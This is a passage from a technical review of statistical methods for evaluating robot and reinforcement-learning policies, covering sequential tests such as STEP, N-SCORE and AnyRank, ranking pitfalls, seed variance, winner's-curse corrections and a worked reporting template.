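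An anytime-valid p-value removes this problem. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the probability that the p-value *ever* falls below 0.05 is at most 5 per cent, however often the experimenter looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, build theirs from a running total of evidence that starts at $X_0=1$. After each pair of runs, one per policy, it changes by

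$$X_{n+1}=\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_1-r_0)\bigr)X_n,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\xi=0.5$, the evidence grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same.

If the policies are equally good, those two changes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, as in a fair bet. If the new policy is worse, the average is below 1. In both cases the evidence starts at 1 and is never negative, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The experimenter can therefore stop when it reaches 20 and call the new policy better. The p-value at any moment is 1 divided by the highest evidence so far.

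In the 14-against-17 example, suppose B alone succeeded in five pairs and A alone in two. The evidence ends at $1.5^5\times0.5^2=1.9$, well below the threshold of 20. If A never succeeded alone, B would have to succeed alone in eight pairs to cross the threshold with this $\xi$.

A 5 per cent error rate limits the chance that a test declares an improvement when there is none. *Beyond Binary Success* proves this limit, but its printed theorem states that a declared improvement is real with 95 per cent probability, which doesn't follow. Suppose 10 of 100 new policies are real improvements and the test detects eight of them. It could also pass 4.5 of the other 90, on average, so 36 per cent of the declared improvements would be false.

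### STEP: success or failure

STEP, a 2025 method from Snyder and colleagues, compares two policies by success rate. The experimenter first sets an error limit and a maximum number of runs. STEP then computes whether to stop or continue for every possible score after each run. It spreads the error limit evenly over the runs, so with a 5 per cent limit and 50 runs, each run adds 0.1 percentage points to the error the test is allowed. Any allowance not used in early runs carries over to later ones.

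The hardware comparisons show how much the required number of runs varies:

| Comparison | Success rates | Runs available per policy | Runs per policy before STEP decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distracting objects | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
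| Carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |

Raising the maximum from 50 to 500 added only four runs to the towel comparison (from 19 to 23) and five to the spill comparison (from 8 to 13). For the carrot comparisons, the researchers calculated that even a near-optimal test, given the true success rates in advance, would need about 500 runs per policy for an 80 per cent chance of reaching a decision.

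The paper reports that STEP needs up to 32 per cent fewer runs than other sequential tests. That figure matches the totals for three simulated tasks, where STEP needed 392 runs per policy and an older method needed 578. The entire difference comes from a block-stacking task on which the two policies succeeded 0 and 3 per cent of the time. On the other two tasks, STEP needed about as many runs as the older method or slightly more. In the hardware comparisons, all the sequential tests stopped after similar numbers of runs.

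STEP works only for success or failure, and it can't continue past the chosen maximum.

### N-SCORE: partial credit

A success rate leaves out what a policy accomplished in the runs it failed. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, describe a policy for serving pancakes that flipped the pancake in all 23 runs but succeeded in only 4. Judged by success rate alone, it looks much like a policy that never moves.

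N-SCORE, published in March 2026, applies the evidence formula above to any score with a known minimum and maximum. It uses past results to choose $\xi$ before each new pair. A large $\xi$ makes the evidence grow faster when one policy is consistently ahead, but shrink faster when results alternate. At $\xi=0.5$, one win and one loss multiply the evidence by 0.75. A poor choice of $\xi$ makes the test slower but doesn't raise its error rate.

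Snyder and colleagues tested it on data from the Toyota Research Institute (TRI). *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by TRI's LBM team (2025), compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one task. The totals below cover five tasks in simulation and five on hardware, and they include the full number of trials for each undecided comparison.

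| Method | Simulated runs | Hardware runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of runs | 2,000 | 500 |
| STEP, success or failure | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

Tests using partial credit reached a decision in four of the five hardware comparisons, while tests using success rates did so in two. Savings were up to 70 per cent over fixed-size tests and 50 per cent over success-or-failure tests on the simulated tasks, but 43 and 24 per cent on hardware. Most of the gain comes from the finer scores rather than N-SCORE itself, since an older anytime-valid method using the same scores needed only 260 hardware runs.

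N-SCORE did better than that older method on continuous scores. It separated four policies from RoboArena, a shared robot-testing project, in 1,419 runs, while the older method used 1,881 and still left one pair undecided.

A policy can score higher on partial credit while finishing the task less often, as with reward in Zeng and Dixit's trials on artificial grass. A laboratory that cares about finished tasks therefore needs to check the success rate as well.

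### AnyRank: many policies

Ranking $M$ policies takes $M(M-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, which is 21 for seven policies and 105 for fifteen. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false result, at least one error is almost certain among 105. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error allowance equally among the comparisons, but with a smaller allowance, each comparison needs more runs before it can end.

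AnyRank, published in October 2026, compares each pair of policies using N-SCORE and, when one comparison is settled, divides its allowance among those that remain. With three policies and a total allowance of 30 per cent, each of the three comparisons starts with 10 per cent. Once one is settled, the other two have 15 per cent each. When another is settled, the last comparison gets the full 30 per cent.

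This is safe because the guarantee limits the chance of making *one or more* errors. If the settled comparison was right, the other comparisons can use its error allowance. If it was wrong, the ranking already contains an error, and a second one doesn't raise that chance.

Simulation can help decide where the allowance starts. Let $d_i$ be the gap that a simulator predicts for pair $i$. The pair's starting share of the total allowance $\alpha^*$ is

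$$\alpha_i=\alpha^*\,\frac{e^{\gamma d_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma d_j}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much weight the simulator gets. Suppose three policies score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 in simulation, with $\gamma=10$ and a total allowance of 10 per cent. The pair with the widest gap starts with 7.1 points, the next with 2.6 and the closest with 0.35. It may seem backwards to give the easiest comparison the most, but it ends quickly and passes its allowance to the harder ones. Badithela and colleagues also tried giving the hardest pairs the most, without passing anything on, and that settled the fewest comparisons.

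The shares add up to the same total whether or not the simulator is right, and only hardware runs count as evidence. A bad simulator can therefore waste runs, but it can't make a false ranking more likely than the limit allows. However, the experimenter must fix the shares before the first hardware run counted in the test.

Even a good simulator saved AnyRank few runs. On a towel-folding task where simulated and real scores correlated at 0.89, AnyRank needed 195 runs with the simulator and 204 without it. On a carrot task where the correlation was 0.18, using the simulator made AnyRank slightly slower.

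AnyRank reportedly needed up to 50 per cent fewer runs than a sequential test with the Bonferroni correction when comparing four RoboArena policies with fairly distinct scores. It set priorities using 20 earlier real runs of each policy, which a laboratory would also have to carry out. On artificial data, it needed 37 per cent fewer runs for ten policies (3,259 instead of 5,191), but only 8 per cent fewer for five.

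### What thousands of runs could and couldn't rank

*RoboArena* (2025) compared seven general-purpose policies on the same type of robot arm. Evaluators scored pairs of policies on tasks they chose themselves. The policies, labelled A to G from highest to lowest average progress over all the data, averaged 0.459, 0.430, 0.428, 0.419, 0.403, 0.350 and 0.051. The leaderboard uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. The basic model gives each policy a score $s$ such that evaluators prefer policy $i$ to policy $j$ with probability $e^{s_i}/(e^{s_i}+e^{s_j})$.

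| Data | AnyRank | Leaderboard's Bradley–Terry model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, E, F, G; 1,200 runs | A > F > G; E not separable from A or F | E > A > F > G |
| All seven; 2,450 runs | A, B, C > F > G; D and E not separable from A, B, C or F | A > D > E > C > B > F > G |
| All seven; 5,106 runs | A, B, C, D, E > F > G | A > E > D > B > C > F > G |

After an average of more than 700 runs per policy, AnyRank still couldn't order the top five. Using every available run, it ranked A above E but couldn't separate B, C or D from either. The Bradley–Terry model always gave a complete order, but the order changed as data arrived. In a larger ranking of fifteen policies, it ranked one policy fourth based on eight comparisons.

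Badithela and colleagues conclude that the model's ranking of E above A has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. As above, this confuses the reliability of the method with the probability that one result is correct. The later data do favour A, however.

Nobody knows the true order of real policies, so the researchers measured error rates on artificial data. In a test with five policies, two of them equally good, a version of AnyRank without a simulator wrongly ranked one of the equal pair above the other in 4.5 per cent of repetitions, within its 5 per cent limit. A Bradley–Terry ranking nearly always makes this error because it almost never produces a tie. Even if one of the pair is counted as very slightly better, Bradley–Terry puts the two in the right order only half the time. This error doesn't matter to someone who just wants a good policy.

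More seriously, the model can rank the policy with the worse average first. Suppose one policy scores 1 in 70 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 0.8 or 0.9. The erratic policy wins 70 per cent of their pairings, so the model ranks it higher, although it averages 0.70 and the steady policy averages 0.85. More data only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking. A variant of the model with a correction for sampling error, given 1,000 comparisons, ranked the policies wrongly in five of six repetitions and reached no decision in the other. The erratic policy benefits from its best runs, as the distractor policies do in offline reinforcement learning.

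AnyRank's results on the TRI data were less dramatic. The data covered three policies, each run 50 times on hardware per task. AnyRank settled the most comparisons in the fewest runs, but the version that ignored simulation did about as well. When the task was pushing a coaster to a mug, simulated and real scores correlated almost perfectly, but two policies were too close to separate in 50 runs.

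### A different room, a different answer

All three guarantees assume that every run is an independent draw from one fixed range of tasks and conditions, so they don't carry over to conditions outside that range. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After the laboratory was reorganised, they tried the same positions again, and the policy failed all eight times. If its success rate had still been 65 per cent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400.

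A change in test conditions can also alter which policy is better, or whether the tests can detect a difference. In TRI's simulated tasks, the policies with broad pretraining were significantly better than the single-task policies on 3 of 16 tasks in familiar conditions and on 10 of 16 in changed ones. They were significantly worse on one task in familiar conditions and on a different one in changed conditions. When told to turn a cup upside down in familiar conditions, the pretrained policy left the robot motionless in 89 of 200 runs, which didn't happen in changed conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the policy π0.5 led Cosmos-Policy by 2.3 points in unchanged scenes and by 6.4 when something changed partway through.

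*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends limiting robustness claims to the conditions tested. A laboratory that wants a guarantee for a new environment has to run the policies there. It could instead pick the environment for each run at random from a mixture, but the guarantee then covers only average performance across that mixture. A policy that is 10 points better in nine kitchens and 50 points worse in the tenth is still 4 points better on average.

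Conditions can also drift during a test, for example if someone bumps a camera. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating the policies within one session, matching their starting positions, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. Badithela and colleagues checked the data for all 34 policies in their study and found no significant drift.

Repeating trials under the same few conditions doesn't extend the guarantee to other conditions. The towel-folding comparison ran each policy ten times from each of five starting positions, so its 50 runs per policy are good evidence about those five positions and much weaker evidence about a sixth. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* likewise argues that the strength of claims about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects the robot tried, not how many runs it made.

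## Reporting selected policies when there are few training seeds

Tests such as STEP and AnyRank compare particular policies, which is enough for a laboratory that has to pick one. Papers usually make the broader claim that a training method produces better policies. Another training run would have produced different policies, so researchers can support that claim only by training more than once.

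### Four sources of variation

Luck enters a selected policy's score at four levels, each nested inside the one before:

| Level | What varies | What more of it improves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | Which set of policies the method happens to produce | The estimate of the method's performance |
| Policies within a run | How good and how different the candidates are | The best policy available |
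| Trial episodes | Which candidate wins | The choice |
| Evaluation episodes | The winner's measured score | The estimate of that one policy's value |

The unit of replication for a claim about a method is the whole procedure, from the start of training to the choice of a policy. Each repetition gives one number, the chosen policy's evaluation score. Each of the three invented runs below produces five policies, which get one trial each, and the policy with the best trial is then evaluated on ten new episodes.

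| Run | Trial returns of policies 1 to 5 | Chosen | Evaluation average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 640, 810, 590, 720, 700 | 2 | 700 |
| B | 880, 760, 690, 900, 740 | 4 | 820 |
| C | 610, 530, 720, 480, 650 | 3 | 580 |

The experiment has three results: 700, 820 and 580. Their mean is 700 and their standard deviation is 120, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 700 ± 298. If single episodes vary around each policy's value with a standard deviation of 100, treating the 30 evaluation episodes as independent results shrinks the interval to ± 52. That interval describes these three policies reasonably well, but it is nearly six times too narrow to describe the method that produced them.

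The fifteen policies are not independent results, because policies from the same run share their training experience and often a neural network. A bad run therefore tends to lower the values of all five of its policies. If the values of policies from the same run have a correlation of 0.75, five of them give as much information about the method's average as 1.25 independent policies.

A researcher who reports only run B has one result, 820, and no way to tell how much it would vary. Choosing the best of five seeds also leaves one result, because the procedure is now "train five times and keep the best". Getting five results from that procedure would take 25 training runs.

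### What more evaluation episodes cannot repair

With $R$ runs and $e$ evaluation episodes for each chosen policy, the standard error of the method's average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+s^2/e}{R}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the chosen policies' true values from run to run, and $s$ is the noise in one episode. Luck in training and luck in the trials both contribute to $\sigma$.

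Suppose the standard deviation is $\sigma = 120$ between training runs and $s = 100$ between episodes within a run. With three runs and $e = 10$ evaluation episodes each, the standard error is 72. Raising the number of episodes per run to 1,000 lowers it only to 69, while doubling the number of runs lowers it to 51. Extra episodes help when $s^2/e$ is large compared with $\sigma^2$, for example when each policy has been scored on one very noisy episode. They can't correct a poor choice made in the trials or the effect of tuning settings on the test environment.

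### Intervals from three, five and twenty runs

The usual interval for a mean is the t-interval, which allows for the spread also being poorly estimated when there are few results. The table uses the standard deviation between runs as its unit. The last column gives the true difference between two methods that a t-test would detect 80 per cent of the time.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for the mean | Detectable difference |
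| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ± 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | ± 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | ± 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | ± 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the SMERL experiment of 2020, Kumar and colleagues plotted a band of ± 0.5 standard deviations around the mean of three seeds. A 95 per cent confidence interval would have been five times as wide. If the scores are normally distributed, a band of ± 0.5 standard deviations contains the method's true average about 52 per cent of the time, and the bands of two equally good methods do not overlap about 31 per cent of the time. A gap between two bands is therefore weak evidence on its own. SMERL did as well as or better than SAC in all nine comparisons, which is stronger evidence, though the comparisons for each robot probably share the same trained policies. The experiments in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* used 20 seeds, enough to detect differences less than a third as large as those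 detectable with three.

The t-interval assumes roughly normal scores. If one training run in five fails completely, there is a 51 per cent chance that three runs will all succeed. When they do, their scores will look consistent, and no formula can detect the risk of failure from those scores alone.

### Where current practice comes from

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated cheetah ten times with the same algorithm, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that a gap this large can occur, but not how often.

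They also criticised papers that report only the top few of several runs, and advised averaging over seeds unless choosing a seed is explicitly part of the algorithm. That exception covers the trial protocol, as long as the paper describes the choice.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often statistical tests find a difference where none exists. They took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and tested whether the groups differed. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test, which resamples the observed scores, found a difference about 10 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, found one slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. Colas et al. recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

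Colas and colleagues also show how to plan the number of runs. In their example, five runs each of two algorithms gave means of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.1). If the true difference was as large as the observed one, a test with five runs each would miss it 51 per cent of the time, and a test with ten each would miss it 19 per cent. These miss rates are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. A two-sided test with ten runs each would miss it about 31 per cent of the time, and would need about 13 runs each to bring that below 20 per cent. They then ran ten of each and found a significant difference.

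A small pilot study can lead to planning too few runs, because five runs often underestimate the spread. In one of their calculations, an underestimate of 40 per cent reduced the recommended number of runs from 17 to 7. They suggest 20 runs for the pilot, which is more than most experiments have in total.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argue that training $N$ times and keeping the best run is a different algorithm, $A^N$. The best of $N$ runs is then a single run of $A^N$, and since $A^N$ is also random, it needs repeated runs too. They are replying to researchers who defend reporting the best of $N$ runs on the grounds that a user could also train this way.

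Agarwal and colleagues' case study covers a benchmark of 26 Atari games. The reported scores for one algorithm, SUNRISE, came from trying eight settings on each game, with three runs per setting, and keeping the best. Agarwal and colleagues scored an older algorithm, DER, in the same way, but with dummy settings that changed nothing. Keeping the best result alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's reported improvement over DER. In the normal model, the best of eight three-run averages lies 0.8 standard deviations of a single run above the true mean, even if all eight settings are identical.

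"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends pooling results across many tasks and reporting intervals when experiments have three to ten runs per task. In its Atari experiments, pooled bootstrap intervals were fairly accurate with five to ten runs per game, while intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30. Tests under perturbation usually resemble the single-game case. A curve with ten obstacle heights has ten points, but the same trained policies produce all of them, so one lucky training run can raise the whole curve.

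Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers, but it can hide the failures that a robustness test is meant to find. If one run in five produces only policies that fall over, the interquartile mean of a large sample leaves out all of those runs. For robustness, the plain mean and the individual run scores are more informative. In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues also suggest averaging the bottom quarter.

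### Guidance since 2023

Later work mostly confirms that three to five runs are too few. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared several kinds of interval on ten runs of a small navigation task. Four of the intervals did not contain the mean estimated from 250 runs. In that example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 for an accurate mean.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) proposes a "variance budget", worked out before anyone celebrates a result. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods 80 per cent of the time, each method needs about

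$$15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. At the run-to-run standard deviation of 5 percentage points that its experiments had, a gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 99. The formula slightly underestimates small samples, since it treats $\sigma$ as known.

The most specific recent guidance on selection is the 2025 Clean Slate protocol from Jackson and colleagues. Its intervals leave out variation between training runs, so it needs to be combined with the advice above on repeating them.

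### Repeating the selection inside each run

A bootstrap can imitate a repetition of the whole experiment if it redraws the data in the same order in which the variation arose:

1. Draw as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, so that some runs may appear twice and others not at all. Each run brings along all its policies and its results at every size of perturbation.
2. Within each drawn run, redraw the trial returns of every policy and apply the selection rule again.
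3. Score the newly chosen policy on redrawn evaluation episodes.
4. Average the scores over the runs.

After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the averages form the interval.

The policy chosen in step 2 may be one that lost in the original experiment, so every candidate needs evaluation episodes. DOMiNO's BipedalWalker test recorded them for every candidate, but SMERL's protocol did not. If each policy has only one trial, redrawing always returns the same number, so the choice never changes.

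If the candidates come from separate seeds, a run in step 1 means a whole set of candidates. Fifteen seeds make three separate sets of five. The budget-curve estimator without repeats averages over all 3,003 possible sets of five, which gives a better estimate of the expected score, but that estimate is still based on only fifteen independent training runs.

With three runs, the bootstrap interval is far too narrow. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs with replacement. One consists of the worst run three times and another of the best run three times, so each of these has a probability of 3.7 per cent. Since a 95 per cent interval leaves out only 2.5 per cent at each end, redrawing the runs alone gives an interval that extends exactly from the worst run to the best. For runs A, B and C this is 580 to 820, compared with 402 to 998 for the t-interval. For any symmetric distribution,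 the range of three results contains the true mean only 75 per cent of the time, because all three fall on the same side of it in one experiment out of four.

Steps 2 and 3 widen the interval a little, but only by double-counting some noise that already contributes to the differences between runs. With few runs, it is safer to average the scores from the repeated selections within each run, then compute a t-interval from those averages.

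### When no fresh episodes remain

If the trials use up the budget and the robot is no longer available, the only score left is the winner's trial score, which is inflated by the winner's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops corrected estimates and confidence intervals for this case.

Their conditional interval accounts for the fact that the winner's score is on record as a winning score only because it beat the runner-up's. If the runner-up averaged $L$, the winner's average $X$ follows a normal distribution with everything below $L$ cut off. The interval contains every true value $\theta$ for which the observed average $x$ would be unsurprising under this distribution, that is, every $\theta$ for which

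$$0.025\le P_\theta(X>x\mid X>L)\le 0.975.$$

The value of $\theta$ that makes this probability 0.5 is the corrected estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low.

A projection interval is simpler. It is wide enough to cover the values of all the candidates at once, so it covers the winner's value whichever candidate wins. Suppose that the best of five policies averages 850 in its trials and that every policy's average has a standard error of 30. The 95 per cent intervals depend on how close the runner-up came:

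| Interval | Runner-up at 750 | Runner-up at 840 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 791 to 909 | 791 to 909 |
| Conditional | 790 to 909 | 516 to 900 |
| Projection | 773 to 927 | 773 to 927 |

When the winner is 100 points ahead, the ranking is unlikely to be due to luck, and the correction changes little. When it is 10 points ahead, the corrected estimate drops from 850 to 795, and the conditional interval is more than three times as wide as the uncorrected one.

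Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid interval. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) summarises it as using the conditional interval when there is a clear winner and otherwise a simultaneous one, like the projection interval. For each policy, the conditional interval is right in 95 per cent of the experiments that policy wins, whereas the hybrid is only guaranteed to be right in 95 per cent of all experiments taken together. This weaker guarantee is enough for a researcher who wants to know how good the selected policy is, whichever policy is selected.

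Newer methods add random noise to the choice. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, report that their method chooses almost as well as picking the top scorers and gives shorter intervals than existing methods. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) includes data thinning among the methods it compares. Thinning uses random numbers to split each average into two independent parts, one for choosing and one for scoring. In a related selection problem, thinning's typical error was still about 1.4 times that of the other methods even when the signal was so strong that selection hardly mattered.

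The corrections in the example above require the standard error of each trial average. One trial per policy isn't enough to estimate it, so they can't correct the result of a SMERL-style test run without fresh episodes. The normal model also fits poorly when some episodes end in a fall. A corrected interval describes the value of one policy from one run, so it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for a claim about the method.

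### The selection rule is part of the method

Researchers in image classification faced a similar problem. A classifier trained on photographs and paintings may have to recognise sketches, and its accuracy on sketches depends on how researchers chose its settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that some papers didn't describe this choice, so readers couldn't rule out that the researchers had used the test images to make it. The paper concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

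Their test suite, DomainBed, compares three rules, which have close counterparts for robot policies:

| DomainBed's rule | Counterpart for policies |
| --- | --- |
| Highest accuracy on held-out images of the training kinds | Highest score in the training environment |
| Highest average accuracy on training kinds left out one at a time | Highest score under perturbations set aside for the choice |
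| Highest accuracy on images of the test kind ("oracle") | Highest score in trials in the new environment |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization", which introduced DomainBed, requires oracle results to be clearly labelled and access to the test data to be limited. DomainBed allows 20 queries per algorithm, one for each combination of settings, and does not allow choosing among snapshots from the same run. The paper still doesn't accept oracle results as a valid benchmark, because the problem it studies allows no test data before the final score. Where a user can run trials on site, reporting a score after selection is legitimate, but the score still needs the label and a baseline given the same trials.

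Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran their entire DomainBed study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, so their standard errors correctly include luck in the search for settings. This required training 45,900 networks. Under these equal conditions, ordinary training that minimises the average error did at least as well as the specialised algorithms. Three runs are still few, and an interval of ± 1 standard error from three results contains the true mean only about 58 per cent of the time.

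### A reporting template, filled in

A report on a selected policy should state the budget, the selection rule and how the fresh evaluation worked. It should also give scores at several budgets and include controls that separate the effects of training from those of selection. The example is an invented experiment with a two-legged runner and an obstacle, in which the new method trains five diverse policies per run.

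| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Average return of the method's chosen policy at obstacle height 0.3 |
| Training | 5 separate runs per method, 5 policies per run |
| Trial budget | 2 episodes per policy, 10 in total for each run |
| Selection rule | Highest average trial return; training score breaks ties |
| Tuning | 60 episodes on a ramp that is not in the test; none with the obstacle |
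| Evaluation | 200 stored episodes per policy; each simulated choice uses 2 as trials and scores the winner on its other 198 |
| Repetition | 1,000 simulated choices in each run, averaged to give one score per run |
| Interval | 95% t-interval over the 5 run scores |

On a real robot, the evaluation would cover fewer policies and episodes, and the report should also list falls and damage during the trials.

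The results include four controls: a single policy, the same selection procedure applied to policies trained without a diversity reward, a policy chosen by training score, and the best policy in the set. Once every policy has been evaluated, the set's average can be calculated without more runs.

| What is scored | Trials | Mean return | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One policy trained on the task reward alone | 0 | 630 | ± 72 |
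| Five policies without diversity, chosen by trials | 10 | 650 | ± 67 |
| Diverse set, average policy | 0 | 580 | ± 70 |
| Diverse set, highest training score | 0 | 640 | ± 72 |
| Diverse set, chosen by trials | 10 | 740 | ± 109 |
| Diverse set, best policy | – | 770 | ± 83 |

The best policy's score is slightly too high, because the same 200 episodes identify it and score it. Repeating the simulated choice with other budgets gives the curve:

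| Trials per policy | Total trials | Diverse set | Without diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (highest training score) | 0 | 640 | 635 |
| 1 | 5 | 710 | 645 |
| 2 | 10 | 740 | 650 |
| 5 | 25 | 758 | 655 |

A headline comparison would set 740 against 630, a gain of 110 points. But a user who can't run trials gets 640, so 100 of the 110 points depend on the trials. The run scores show how certain that part is:

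| Run | Highest training score | Chosen by trials | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 640 | 780 | 140 |
| 2 | 690 | 690 | 0 |
| 3 | 700 | 850 | 150 |
| 4 | 560 | 620 | 60 |
| 5 | 610 | 760 | 150 |

Both scores in each row come from the same trained set, so the interval should use the five differences between them. This gives 100 ± 84, which excludes zero. A good training run raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels that shared effect. Treating the two columns as unrelated would ignore this and widen the interval to 100 ± 112.

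The experiment supports the claim that ten trials improve the choice within the diverse sets, but it doesn't establish that training for diversity beats ordinary training with the same trials. With equal trials, the diverse set scores 90 points higher than the set without diversity, but these scores come from separate training runs, and the interval is ± 111. By the variance-budget formula, detecting a true difference of 90 points would take about 11 runs per method, and probably more, since the estimate of the spread comes from only five runs.
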